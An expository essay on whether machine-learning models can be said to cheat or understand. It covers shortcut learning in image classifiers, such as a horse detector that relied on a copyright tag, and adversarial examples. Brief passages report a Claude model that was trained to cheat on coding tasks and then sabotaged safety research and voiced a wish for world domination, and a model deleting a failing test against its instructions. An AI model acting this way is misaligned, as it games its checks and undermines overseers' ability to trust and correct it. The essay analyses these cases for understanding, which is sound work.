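# Did the model cheat, and did it understand? Reading machine-learning success without assuming a human mind

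## What it means to call a model an alien intelligence, and what "cheated" and "understood" claim

Machine learning is a way of building software without writing out the steps of the task. Programmers write a general procedure that adjusts a program on examples until its answers come out right, and the finished program is called a model. Models now label photographs, play chess, prove theorems and hold conversations. People describe these successes with words they use about each other, saying that a model "cheated" if it scored well by a trick and "understood" if it scored well without one. Both words carry assumptions about how a person would do the task, but a model may have reached its score another way. For instance, one image classifier recognised horses by a copyright tag on the photographs. Whether it cheated depends on what cheating is and how the classifier came to rely on the tag.

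### How training works

Most current models are neural networks. A neural network is a long calculation that takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, puts them through many layers of multiplication and addition, and produces an answer, such as a score for each possible label. Engineers call the multipliers weights. A large language model, a network that processes and produces text, can have hundreds of billions of them.

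Training repeats one small step a great many times. The training program feeds an example into the network, compares the output with the answer the example should get, and reduces the difference to a single number, the error. It then works out, for each weight, how steeply the error would change if that weight went up a little, and moves the weight in the direction that lowers the error:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the error

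In the 2015 *Nautilus* article *Artificial Intelligence Is Already Weirdly Inhuman*, David Berreby describes a standard case of training a neural network. Programmers collect thousands of handwritten letters and label each one. The training procedure corrects the network's wrong guesses until the network sorts the whole collection properly. The network can then label a "d" that was never in the collection, and nobody has to write a definition of a "d". Berreby compares this to ordering in a restaurant, where the customer asks for a grilled cheese and a salad and leaves the cooking to the kitchen.

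Language models go through the same process in two phases. In pre-training, the examples are stretches of text and the right answer is whatever word came next. The error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that word, so it is 0.69 for a probability of one in two and 4.6 for one in a hundred. In post-training, developers adjust the same weights further so that the model answers questions helpfully. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, which replaces the right answer with a reward (a score for a whole response or a finished task) and makes high-scoring responses more likely.

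The error and the reward both depend only on the network's output, not on how the network reached it. Suppose one person wrote every "d" in Berreby's collection and used blue ink, while everybody else used black. A network that relies on shape and one that relies on ink colour would both make no errors on this collection, and the training program has no other measure for choosing between them. Shape and ink colour are both input features, meaning patterns in the data on which a model's answer depends. Ink colour is also a shortcut, because it predicts the right answer in the data at hand but is not what the task was about, and it fails as soon as somebody writes a "d" in black. The design of the network and the size of the training steps make some solutions easier to reach than others, but these need not be the ones that come naturally to a person.

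Developers sometimes deliberately avoid grading how a model reaches its answer. Many language models now write reasoning text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, explains in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that the company rewards the outcome of this reasoning and tries not to grade the text, so that training gives the model no direct incentive to hide anything in it. He concedes that this is getting harder as reasoning mixes with messages and tool use that developers do have to grade.

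### The case for calling it alien

Robin Hill, who teaches computer science at the University of Wyoming, argues in a blog post for Communications of the ACM that there was never a reason to expect a non-human system to discern "our" features. Hill was answering the complaint that nobody understands how large AI models work. Researchers search a dog classifier for nodes (the network's individual units) that match a wet nose, ears and fur, and call the network mysterious when they find none. Hill replies that people may not go by noses and fur themselves. They recognise things without being able to report accurately how, and the real cue might be the gait or the tilt of the head. Lists of human features also go out of date. Western societies once sorted personalities by blood, bile, melancholy and phlegm, but nobody today would expect to find a node for phlegm.

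Hill concludes from this that the search for meaningful nodes is misguided, but the argument shows only that human features are not guaranteed to turn up. Researchers can check whether they do in a particular network by looking for internal features, and in language models they have found a good many. The internal state of a network at any moment is a long list of numbers. An internal feature is a direction in that state, a particular combination of the numbers, that stands for something, such as "Texas". *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), by Marks, Lindsey and Olah, three researchers at the AI company Anthropic, describes work from 2024 that found internal features for sycophancy, secrecy and sarcasm. These features were strongly active on text in which people showed those traits, and when the researchers added one to the model's internal state, its replies took on the trait.

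Hill's distinction between two sorts of data partly explains this. A system that learns from words learns from something people made. Hill's example is word2vec, a program that turns words into lists of numbers, in which "king" and "queen" differ in about the way that "male" and "female" do. Hill finds that intriguing but asks how it could be otherwise, given the source of the words. Light in a photograph is not already sorted into human categories, so there is less reason to expect human features in a network that learns from pixels. Marks and colleagues caution that, in their own field, the features a model keeps from human text may be easier to interpret than those that arise later in training. If so, researchers are finding familiar features because those are the ones they can interpret.

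Pachocki reaches the word "alien" from a different starting point. He describes AI as "grown more than designed", the product of repeating a simple optimisation step with an enormous amount of computing power. He says the resulting intelligence is "not directly comparable to human intelligence", partly because a system can surpass people on many tasks and trail them on others. It becomes very useful or very dangerous once it surpasses them on enough tasks, without ever matching them on all. He also argues that, because machine intelligence comes from a different process, nobody can assume that it follows human principles by default or extends them to new situations as a person would. The essay offers no measurements for these claims. They are his judgment as an insider who has watched the training runs, and he admits that the results sometimes surprise the people who run them.

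The paper *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) shows that "alien" can mean quite different things. In Stanisław Lem's novel *Solaris*, scientists study a sentient ocean whose inner organisation they cannot work out. Pachocki uses the word in a weaker sense, to describe where an intelligence came from and what it is good at. An idea can also be alien in origin, yet human scientists can understand it once somebody has written it down. Only Lem's sense implies that looking inside is hopeless, and many researchers assume otherwise. TechSpot, drawing on a feature in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that a small but growing group studies language models as biologists would study an unfamiliar organism, by observing behaviour and tracing internal signals.

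### An older idea: the space of possible minds

Comparisons between machines and other non-human minds go back at least to 1984, when the British computer scientist Aaron Sloman published "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds", which Ball quotes at length in *The Book of Minds* (2022). Sloman began with the accepted facts that adults differ from infants, people from chimpanzees, chimpanzees from mice, and all of them from machines, which also differ from one another when they run different programs. He argued that the space of such systems has many discontinuities and "not two but many extremes", rather than a single scale with minds at the top or a single boundary between things with minds and things without. Sloman thought it more sensible to record what each system can and cannot do, and then to explain which mechanisms give it those abilities.

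Later writers described a larger space of possible minds, with a smaller human share. The AI researcher Murray Shanahan (2018), in *The Space of Possible Minds*, includes extraterrestrials, forms of life that could have evolved but never did, and every way engineers might build AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in essays on the site Read the Sequences, draws all humans as a tiny dot on a map of possible minds, and compares the word "AI" to a word for everything that isn't a duck. Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, offers a proof that the space is infinite, because any mind with a favourite number can be copied with the next number as its favourite, and this can be repeated forever.

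That proof shows less than it appears to, because minds that differ in one trivial fact are not very varied. Knowing how many kinds of mind are possible also doesn't help us predict which kind a particular training procedure will produce. Sloman's method of comparing systems ability by ability and mechanism by mechanism is more useful.

### The objection from human writing

Language models are the hard case for the alien framing, because their training data is mostly human writing. Marks and colleagues describe three common pictures of an AI assistant (a shallow pattern-matcher, an inscrutable alien and a digital human) and defend something close to the last. In one of their examples, a pre-trained model writes a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants, and David writes a lukewarm reference. To continue such stories well, a network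 needs some model of what Linda and David each want and know. They argue that pre-training on a vast quantity of text therefore makes the network able to simulate a great range of characters, most of them human. Post-training then selects and refines one character, the Assistant, which users talk to. On this account, human-like behaviour comes from the training data. For example, one Claude model that was running a small vending business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. In a shorter account, *The persona selection model*, Anthropic writes that it would not know how to train an assistant that was not human-like.

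This is a good objection to the idea that everything about a language model must be strange, but it tells us much less about how the network works. Marks and colleagues separate the character from the network that produces it. They think it sensible to ascribe beliefs and goals to the character, but doubt that the same terms suit the network. They also list mistakes that no ordinary person makes, such as stating that 9.11 is greater than 9.9 despite being generally advanced at mathematics. They think these happen because the network is attempting a human-like character and lacks the ability to produce it accurately. That may well be right, though it makes the theory hard to refute, since almost any odd behaviour could count as a poor performance of a normal character. If it is right, a human-sounding answer can rest on arithmetic that is nothing like a person's.

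The human influence may also weaken as training goes on. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) state their conclusion in their paper's title, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. Anthropic similarly worries that longer and more intensive post-training could make models less like the characters they began from, and notes that the scale of post-training grew substantially during 2025. The objection has little force to begin with for a chess program that trains by playing against itself, or a classifier that learns from pixels.

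### What "cheated" claims

Philosophers have worked out what cheating requires mostly by looking at sport. In *The True Nature of Cheating*, Swain and Brand (2008) test a definition against difficult cases. Under their initial definition, a player or coach cheats by intentionally breaking a formal rule of the game to gain an unfair advantage. This excludes much rule-breaking. A player who does not understand a rule may break it and take the penalty without cheating. So may a lineman who loses his temper and shouts insults, since he is not seeking an advantage.

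Harder cases require changes to the definition. If a baseball player took performance-enhancing drugs before the league had a rule against them, Swain and Brand think he cheated, because an unwritten convention already forbade it. As evidence, they point out that players go to great lengths to deny using such drugs, while nobody denies lifting weights. The definition therefore has to include informal rules. A coach who fields ineligible players only because the other side is doing so is also cheating, even though he wants to remove an unfair advantage, so the motive in the definition has to widen to improving one's chances of winning. But a football team that deliberately lets the play clock expire late in a game and accepts the penalty breaks a formal rule in order to win, and nobody minds, because a convention of the sport permits the tactic. An informal rule can therefore excuse breaking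 a formal rule, or forbid something that no formal rule covers.

In *Cheating*, the legal scholar Stuart Green (2004) considers taxpaying, marriage and insider trading as well as sport. On his account, a person cheats only if they break a fair and mandatory rule that the authorities enforce even-handedly, intending to gain an advantage over someone with whom they have a cooperative relationship governed by rules. The rule must also regulate conduct rather than define a practice.

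The two accounts differ in detail, but they share four conditions: a rule in force, a breach of it, awareness of the rule, and an advantage sought by breaking it. The network that goes by blue ink meets none of them. Nobody gave it a rule against using colour, and it was not seeking an advantage over anyone. A program that exploits a bug in a video game is a little closer. The game's code allowed the move, so any rule the program broke was an unwritten expectation of the designer's, about which the program had no information. A language model that deletes a failing test after its instructions forbade exactly that meets the first two conditions, since it received the rule as text and the breach is on record. Whether it was aware of the rule and sought an advantage by breaking it remains open, but evidence can bear on both questions, such as whether its behaviour changes when the instruction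 changes or whether its reasoning text mentions the rule.

An experiment at Anthropic shows why it matters whether a behaviour breaks a rule. According to Anthropic, training a Claude model to cheat on coding tasks also led it to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination. Those wider effects disappeared when the researchers explicitly asked for the cheating during training. Anthropic still called the requested behaviour "cheating", but it no longer met the ordinary conditions for the word, since a person who does what the task-setter asks breaks no rule.

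### What "understood" claims

"Understood" is less precise, because people use it in at least three ways. Sometimes it means reliable success, as in Yampolskiy's behavioural definition, under which two minds understand each other if they produce similar outputs from the same inputs. Sometimes it means a grasp of causes and connections, as when a doctor knows why a drug works and not only that it does. And sometimes it means that the right sort of process is running inside. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) contrasts a model that looks up sums in a memorised table with one that has learned a general procedure for addition, though both give the same answers to the sums in the table.

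In practice, a machine can understand in one sense but not in another. Machines score many written tests correctly, which is a kind of reliable success. But Berreby recounts that in 2012 a system built to grade essays gave a perfect score to a nonsense essay by Les Perelman, a former writing professor at MIT. The essay began by declaring that "college is ambiguous" and later blamed high costs on the pay of teaching assistants. It had long words and tidy sentences, but the system had no grasp of whether they amounted to an argument.

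It is easy to slide from one sense of "understood" to another without noticing. Marks and colleagues write that continuing a worked solution to 347 × 28 requires an understanding of the algorithm for multi-digit multiplication. They are inferring internal organisation from successful output, and the inference may be true or false of any given network. Someone who knows that a model's internal process is unlike a person's may just as easily conclude that it has no understanding of any kind, but this assumes that the right process must be the human one.

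### Two opposite errors, and how to check for them

Anthropomorphism means attributing human thoughts, motives or abilities to something without enough evidence. An owner comes home to a torn cushion and says the dog looks guilty, when it may only be reacting to an angry voice. Anthropocentric bias is the opposite error. It means denying that something has an ability because it doesn't show or achieve it in the human way. A visitor shows the dog a photograph of its owner, gets no reaction, and decides that it can't recognise her, although it could pick her out by smell.

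Both errors confuse competence, what a system can do, with performance, what it shows on a given occasion. The terms come from the linguist Noam Chomsky, and Millière and Rathkopf illustrate them with an exam. A student who copies the answers performs well without competence, while a well-prepared student who panics performs badly despite having it. The examiner can't tell from a single score which student she has, but she could change the numbers in the questions or let the student retake the exam in a quiet room. The equivalent for a model is an intervention, which means deliberately changing an input or an internal state to see whether the output changes as an explanation predicts. If the blue-ink explanation is right, the network will fail to recognize a "d" in black ink and may well mistake a blue "b" for a "d".

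A verdict on any particular model therefore needs answers to five questions.

1. What did people say that the model did?
2. What was it relying on?
3. How did anyone find that out?
4. Would a person have done it that way?
5. Does the word hold up?

Answering the fourth question does not settle the fifth. People cheat too, so a humanlike method may still be cheating. A model can also add by a method no schoolchild would recognise and get the right sum for numbers that were not in its training data.

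## The image classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag

In the early 1900s Wilhelm von Osten, a retired schoolteacher in Berlin, showed audiences a horse named Hans that seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with a hoof. A commission that examined Hans in 1904 found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then changed the conditions one at a time. Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer or when blinkers kept the questioner out of his sight. Pfungst eventually saw that questioners leaned forward a little to watch the hoof and unknowingly moved their heads when the count reached the right number. Hans started and stopped tapping in response to these movements.

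More performances would never have revealed how the horse Clever Hans got his answers, because a horse that watches the questioner's head taps the same number as one that adds, as long as the questioner knows the sum. Researchers now use the name "Clever Hans" for a model that gets right answers from a cue its makers did not intend. The best-known case also involves horses.

### Two classifiers with the same score on horses

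PASCAL VOC 2007 is a public collection of 9,963 photographs that researchers used for years to compare image classifiers. Its labels record which of twenty kinds of object, including horses, boats and aeroplanes, appear in each photograph. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared two programs on this collection.

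One was a Fisher-vector classifier, an older design. It represents the edges in small patches of a greyscale image as numbers and compares the patches with a vocabulary of 256 typical patterns. It summarises these comparisons separately for eight areas, such as the whole image or one quarter of it. The "horse" score is a weighted sum of the summaries. The other was a deep neural network trained first on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, and then on PASCAL pictures.

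The benchmark's usual measure is average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks pictures that contain an object above those that do not. Across all twenty categories, the neural network averaged 72.1% and the older program 60.0%. On horses they were almost level, at 81.6% and 80.5%. From the scores alone, a reader would conclude that the older program was unusually good at horses.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then made relevance maps, which show how much each part of an input contributed to a model's answer. For the neural network, the maps highlighted the horse and its rider. For the Fisher-vector classifier, they highlighted the lower left corner, where some photographs had a small copyright tag naming their source. The researchers found these tags on about a fifth of the horse pictures, which came from the same horse-themed website, and nobody had noticed them in almost a decade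 of use.

The bright corner on the map only suggested that the classifier relied on the tag, so the researchers tested this by editing pictures. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher-vector classifier no longer labelled it a horse, while the neural network's score hardly changed. They then added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a green meadow, which the Fisher-vector classifier had correctly rejected as a horse, and it now labelled the car a horse.

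The classifier had similar problems with other categories. Its "boat" score depended on water in the lower part of the picture, and the boats themselves often lowered the score because they hid the water. When the researchers tried a picture of a shipwreck on land, the classifier labelled it an aeroplane.

The classifier used the tag to recognise horses in only some pictures. Four in five horse pictures had no tag, and the classifier could not have scored 80% if it had failed on all of those. Where there was a tag, it was the strongest cue, and the classifier found a considerably larger share of the tagged horses than of the untagged ones. In pictures without a tag, it relied on other cues, sometimes the horse itself.

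Lapuschkin and colleagues attribute the difference between the programs partly to design. Summarising each area of the picture separately makes it easy to give weight to something that always appears in the same corner. The neural network used input features from ImageNet, which has labels for zebras and sorrel horses, to classify the PASCAL pictures.

### How a relevance map divides up a score

The maps come from a method called layer-wise relevance propagation. It treats the model's output score as a quantity to share out among the pixels, so that the pixels' shares add up to the score. The sharing starts at the output and goes backwards one layer at a time. Each unit passes its relevance down to the units that fed it, in proportion to what each of them contributed:

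relevance of a unit = sum, over the units it feeds, of (its contribution ÷ all contributions to that unit) × that unit's relevance

A simplified, hypothetical horse detector has three inputs: a tag of strength 1, a mane of strength 2 and grass of strength 1. Two units, A and B, sit between the inputs and the output.

- A = 3 × tag + 0.5 × mane = 3 + 1 = 4
- B = 1 × mane + 2 × grass = 2 + 2 = 4
- horse score = 2 × A + 0.5 × B = 8 + 2 = 10

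In the backward pass, A gets a relevance of 8 and B gets 2, because those are the points they contributed to the total of 10. The tag supplied three quarters of A's total, so it gets 6 of A's 8 points, and the mane gets the other 2. The mane and the grass each supplied half of B's total, so they get 1 point each. The final shares are 6 for the tag, 3 for the mane and 1 for the grass, which add up to 10. The tag would be the brightest spot on a map of these shares.

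An input's share of the score differs from the score's sensitivity to a small change in that input. In the toy detector, the mane accounts for 3 points, but raising it by one unit adds only 1.5. Lapuschkin and colleagues prefer the shares because they explain the score itself rather than how it would change if the inputs changed slightly.

Real networks complicate this, because some contributions are negative and tend to cancel others. The sharing rule has several versions that treat negative contributions differently, and the choice affects the map. For the Fisher-vector classifier, the last step could only spread relevance evenly over each image patch, so its maps are blurrier than the neural network's. In the toy detector, removing the tag lowers the score by exactly the 6 points that the map assigns to it. The two numbers may not match in a real network, where units interact, which is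 one reason to remove the tag and measure the change in score.

### Sorting the maps into strategies

Few people will look through thousands of maps, and a handful may miss the ones that matter. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore wrote a procedure, spectral relevance analysis, that sorts maps into groups:

1. Compute a relevance map for every picture in a category.
2. Shrink each map to a coarse grid, 20 by 20 in their tests, so that the maps are comparable.
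3. Link each map to the few others that resemble it most, and look for groups with many links inside them and few between them.
4. Estimate the number of groups from a list of numbers called eigenvalues, which a calculation on the links produces. There is one zero for every completely separate group, and a few values near zero followed by a jump for groups that are almost separate.

A person then looks at examples from each group and decides whether the strategy is sound. For horses, the Fisher-vector classifier's maps showed four strategies. One relied on a horse and rider, another on hurdles and other riding equipment, and two on the copyright tag, one in upright pictures and the other in wide ones. The neural network's horse maps formed a single group, as did the photographs themselves, so the tag strategies were visible only in the Fisher-vector classifier's maps.

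The maps also showed that the neural network was not relying on hurdles, although both classifiers did better on pictures that contained them. The network's relevance lay on the horse and the rider's knees. Pictures with hurdles tend to show a horse from the front in mid-jump, and the network was good at that view.

The same procedure revealed a shortcut in the neural network that had passed the horse test. The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had padded each photograph to a square by repeating its edge pixels. A wide photograph of an aeroplane in flight gets blank blue strips above and below. In one group of aeroplane maps, most of the relevance was in these strips. The researchers had already looked at maps for all twenty categories by eye and missed this.

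To check, the researchers filled the strips in other ways. Random noise lowered the aeroplane score the most, and sky blue lowered it much less than a random colour did. Adding plain strips of a suitable colour to pictures without an aeroplane raised the aeroplane score, and strips above and below the picture raised it more than strips at the sides. The network still relied mainly on the aeroplanes themselves. A model can use a shortcut and a sound strategy at once, so a high score may come from a mixture of the two.

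### Shortcut learning

Robert Geirhos and colleagues gave the general problem its usual name in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020). By their definition, a shortcut must fail when conditions change, as in the blue-ink example. A pattern that keeps predicting the right answer is therefore not a shortcut, even if people do not use it.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, show how an ordinary test can miss such a shortcut. They trained a network to say whether a small square was dark or bright. In 98% of the training pictures, the brightness of the background gave the answer away. The network got 97.5% right on validation pictures with the same mix, but only 51.1%, about what guessing would achieve, on a test set in which every combination of square and background was equally common. On the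 worst combination it got 1.8%. Delzer and Bender attribute this to simplicity bias, meaning that networks tend to learn the easiest of several cues that predict the answer. The validation pictures come from the same source as the training pictures, so a network that relies on the background also scores well on them.

People often illustrate the problem with a story about a military program that was supposed to detect tanks but had learned incidental features of the photographs, such as snow or trees. Šekrst (2026), in *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest*, calls the story's historical details shaky and cites the horse tag as a confirmed example. The horse case is also better to reason from because the pictures, the classifier and the tests are all on record.

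In 2018, John Zech and colleagues published one of the best-known medical cases, about a network for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays. According to Delzer and Bender, the network relied on markers in the images that differed from hospital to hospital. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, so the markers helped to predict the diagnosis. A doctor might also reasonably consider how common a disease is at a hospital, but the people who wanted this network wanted a diagnosis based on the lungs, and a hospital's marker doesn't help with an X-ray from somewhere new.

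### What a relevance map cannot settle

Relevance maps can look convincing without showing what a network learned. Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed a test for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and compared the maps from before and after. Randomising the weights destroys whatever the network learned, so a map that explains what it learned should change a great deal. The maps from some popular methods barely changed, and mostly traced the outlines in the picture, as an edge detector would.

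In 2020 Leon Sixt and colleagues extended the worry to layer-wise relevance propagation, reporting that its maps hardly depended on a network's later layers. Alexander Binder and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the horse study, replied in 2023 that the test was flawed. Units with large values tend to stay influential even when the layers above them are random, so a good map should change only partly. They also showed that uninformative maps could do well on the test. The method's general reliability remains in dispute, but the horse result does not depend on it, because the map was used only to decide where to look and the evidence came from the edited pictures.

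Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* that maps of this kind can also miss a model's dependence on the size or position of an object or on the colour profile of the image, and that they cannot highlight a feature that is absent. The aeroplane case came close to the second limit. The map marked the strips, but what mattered was that they were empty, and that became clear only when the researchers filled them with something else.

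A heatmap of one picture that shows no reliance on a spurious cue is weak evidence that the classifier ignores the cue, since the picture may not contain it. People can also alter inputs or training data so that a biased model's explanations don't reveal its bias, and *Model Science* (Biecek and Samek, 2025) cites a survey of these methods.

### Later cases and attempts at repair

The horse classifier learned from labels, but unsupervised models, which learn to represent or group data without labels, can also rely on irrelevant features. Biecek and Samek, summarising work by Kauffmann and colleagues (2025), report that even leading unsupervised models can rely on a logo embedded in the picture or on fine-grained noise. In one case, models for detecting anomalies were sensitive to whether an image had gone through antialiasing, a smoothing step that removes jagged edges, as Schnake, Schöppenthau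 and colleagues (2026) note in *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*. Antialiasing affects the whole image, so a map of pixels would not reveal this sensitivity. Kauffmann and colleagues found it by assigning relevance to coarse and fine patterns instead of to places in the image.

Finding a shortcut does not remove it. Delzer and Bender tested five repair methods on nine versions of five image collections, under deliberately hard conditions. In most versions, each rare combination that breaks the shortcut appeared in only 8 of 800 training pictures and 2 of 200 validation pictures. Four of the methods require knowing which pictures contain the misleading cue, so the researchers also tried to identify those pictures with the 2019 sorting procedure.

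The procedure worked almost perfectly for the squares but failed completely on photographs of faces in which gender predicted hair colour. On tissue images from two hospitals, it sometimes grouped the pictures by a stray black bar instead of by the hospitals' different stains. It also did poorly with a watermark that appeared on every face and varied only in opacity, unlike the copyright tag in 2019, which was either there or not. Of the 30 pictures it put in the group of unsmiling faces with a bold watermark, 6 belonged there. Delzer and Bender usually had to draw the groups by hand, and they doubt that someone who did not already know the cue could have done the same.

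The most consistent repair method was Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, the subject of the paper by Bender and colleagues. It alters a picture until the model changes its answer, then asks a teacher whether the feature the model is meant to detect has changed too. If the model switches from "not smiling" to "smiling" because the watermark got bolder, the teacher labels the picture "not smiling" and it is added to the training data. The method came first in six of the nine versions. On the squares, it raised average accuracy across the four combinations from 51.1% to 94.5%.

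That result deserves some caution. The two researchers who made the comparison also worked on the method, and the teacher in these tests was a second network, rather than a person, that had trained on data without the misleading correlation. In practice, someone who had such data could train the model on it directly. The method also made no difference on one version of the tissue images, where accuracy stayed at 75.4%. With only two validation pictures for a rare combination, choosing the best settings for any of the methods was partly luck.

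Meanwhile, new medical datasets keep raising the old problem. Researchers hope to detect illnesses from recordings of speech, and the equivalent of Pfungst's test is to take the speech out. An earlier study had done this for the Pitt collection and detected Alzheimer's disease with nearly 100% accuracy from the silent parts alone. Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise?*, repeated the exercise with five other collections. They trained the same kind of classifier on full recordings, on the first second only, and on the stretches without speech joined together. Their measure, the weighted F1 score, runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many cases a classifier finds with how often it is right. With one of their three sets of audio features, the results for the original recordings were:

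| Collection | What the classifier predicts | Full recording | First second | Silence only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO | Dysarthria (impaired control of the speech muscles) | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| DAIC-WOZ | Depression | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Neurovoz | Parkinson's disease | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| MDVR-KCL | Parkinson's disease | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| UCLASS | Where the recording took place | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.89 |

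The most telling result comes from the UCLASS collection. Since everyone in it stutters, Jouaiti and Ma had the classifier predict the recording site instead, and it could do so from silence alone. So if patients and healthy volunteers are recorded in different rooms, a classifier can tell them apart by the room rather than by signs of the illness.

The other rows are less clear. TORGO has only 15 speakers, so a test on a fifth of them involves about three people. In DAIC-WOZ about three quarters of the participants are not depressed, and a program that always answered "not depressed" would score about 0.66, so a score of 0.74, whether from silence or from speech, is only a modest improvement. In the two Parkinson's collections, removing the speech lowered the score, which suggests that the voices carried real information. Jouaiti and Ma do not claim that all of the performance comes from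 such cues, or to know exactly what the cues are.

### Did the horse classifier cheat?

Lapuschkin and colleagues write that people would call the horse classifier's behaviour cheating, and they also use the word for a program that played pinball by nudging the table. But the classifier meets the ordinary conditions for cheating no better than the network that relied on blue ink. No rule required the classifier to rely on the animal, and nothing in its training data of pictures and labels marked the corner with the tag as off limits. The program is a weighted sum of edge patterns, and no part of it represents a rule, an examiner or a rival. Lapuschkin and colleagues concede that connecting the tag with horses is completely valid in the world the dataset portrays.

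A researcher could have cheated on the same benchmark by noticing the tags, writing a program to detect them and entering it in a competition as a horse recogniser. That researcher would have known what the judges wanted and misled them. The people who labelled the pictures could see the horses and did not need the tag, which is probably why nobody noticed it. Hans was no more a cheat than the classifier, and von Osten did not cheat either, because he did not know that he was giving signals.

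"Understood" is the wrong word for a simpler reason. Lapuschkin and colleagues think it obvious that the classifier has no real concept of a horse, and there is good evidence for that, since adding the copyright tag to a picture of a car made the classifier label it a horse. The neural network is harder to judge. Its horse score held up when the tag was removed, which rules out one shortcut, but adding plain strips of a sky-like colour along the top and bottom of pictures without aeroplanes raised its aeroplane score.

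## Image models that use patterns people cannot see

The copyright tag and the blank strips around the aeroplanes were easy to see once somebody looked in the right place, but image models also rely on patterns that people do not notice even when they know where to look. Much of the evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered on purpose to make a model give a wrong answer. In some of them, the change is too small for a person to detect.

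In 2014 Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy added a faint speckle to a photograph of a panda. People still saw a panda, but a neural network now labelled the picture a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. The philosopher Buckner collects other cases in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020). Stickers on a stop sign made a network read it as a yield sign, and a pair of patterned glasses made face-recognition software mistake a 40-year-old man for the actress Milla Jovovich 87% of the time. People can see the stickers and glasses but ignore them when reading the sign or recognising the face.

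### How a tiny change flips an answer

Making an adversarial example takes the same arithmetic as training, except that the attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels, to lower the error for a wrong label such as "gibbon":

new pixel = old pixel − step size × slope of the error for "gibbon"

After each step, the attacker cuts back any change that exceeds a set limit, so the picture stays almost identical to the original. Engineers call this procedure projected gradient descent.

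Such small changes work because they add up. Suppose a simple classifier has 3,000 pixel values between 0 and 1, multiplies each by a weight of either 1 or −1, and adds the results. If an attacker moves every pixel by 0.01 in whichever direction raises the sum, it goes up by 30. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel, typically shifting the sum by about 0.5. So a speckle that looks like noise to a person can affect the classifier much more than real noise of the same size.

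Adversarial examples made for one network often fool others with a different design, and often produce the same wrong label. Many researchers first blamed these errors on overfitting, in which a network learns accidental details of its particular training pictures, but the shared mistakes are hard to explain if each network has learned different accidents.

### Useful features and robust features

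In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that photographs contain faint patterns that predict the label. Networks learn these patterns because they help with classification, and an attacker can reverse them with a tiny change to the image.

Their definitions cover a choice between two classes, such as cat and dog, with the label y equal to +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog. A feature f is any calculation that turns a picture x into a number, such as a measure of how furry the animal looks. They rescale each feature so that its average over all pictures is 0 and its variance is 1. The product y · f(x) is positive when the feature points to the right class and negative when it points to the wrong one. With E standing for the average over all pictures, and Δ for the set of changes that an attacker may make:

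- f is useful if E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ above 0.
- f is robustly useful if E[ lowest value of y · f(x + δ) over all δ in Δ ] ≥ γ, for some γ above 0.

A useful, non-robust feature passes the first test, but its average falls below zero in the second. For instance, suppose ear shape has a usefulness of 0.8 and the allowed changes can lower it by at most 0.1. It still scores at least 0.7 under attack, so it is robust. A faint pixel pattern might have a usefulness of 0.6, which the same changes can lower by 0.9 to −0.3, so that it counts as evidence for the wrong animal.

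Ordinary training treats the ears and the pixel pattern alike, since both lower the error. Adversarial training distinguishes between them by finding, at each step, the allowed change to the picture that raises the error most, then adjusting the weights to reduce the error on the altered picture. Patterns that are easy to reverse therefore stop helping.

### Training on labels that look wrong

To show that the faint patterns are useful on their own, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which nothing a person can see predicts the label correctly. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, and a subset of ImageNet:

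1. Train an ordinary network on the original pictures.
2. For each training picture, choose a new class, either at random or by a fixed rule that sends each old class to one particular new class.
3. Alter the picture very slightly until the network assigns it to the new class.
4. Store the altered picture with the new class as its label. A person looking at the set sees, for example, a dog with the label "frog".
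5. Train a new network, from scratch, on these pictures and labels only.
6. Test the new network on ordinary, unaltered pictures with their correct labels.

The new networks got the following shares of the ordinary test pictures right:

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, new labels at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
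| Altered pictures, new labels by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would get 10% on CIFAR-10. The lowest row is the most informative because the visible content there is misleading. If the rule relabels every dog as a frog, a network that learns from visible shapes will call an ordinary dog a frog. The new network can call it a dog only if it has learned the faint dog patterns, which it saw on pictures of some other animal.

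The researchers also did the opposite and tried to leave only robust features in the training pictures. Using an adversarially trained network, they altered an unrelated picture for each original until the network's last internal layer responded to both in the same way. A new network given only ordinary training on the altered pictures was accurate and resisted attacks much better than usual. When they repeated this with an ordinary network in place of the adversarially trained one, the new network was accurate but had almost no resistance. Vulnerability to attack therefore depends on the training pictures as well as the training procedure.

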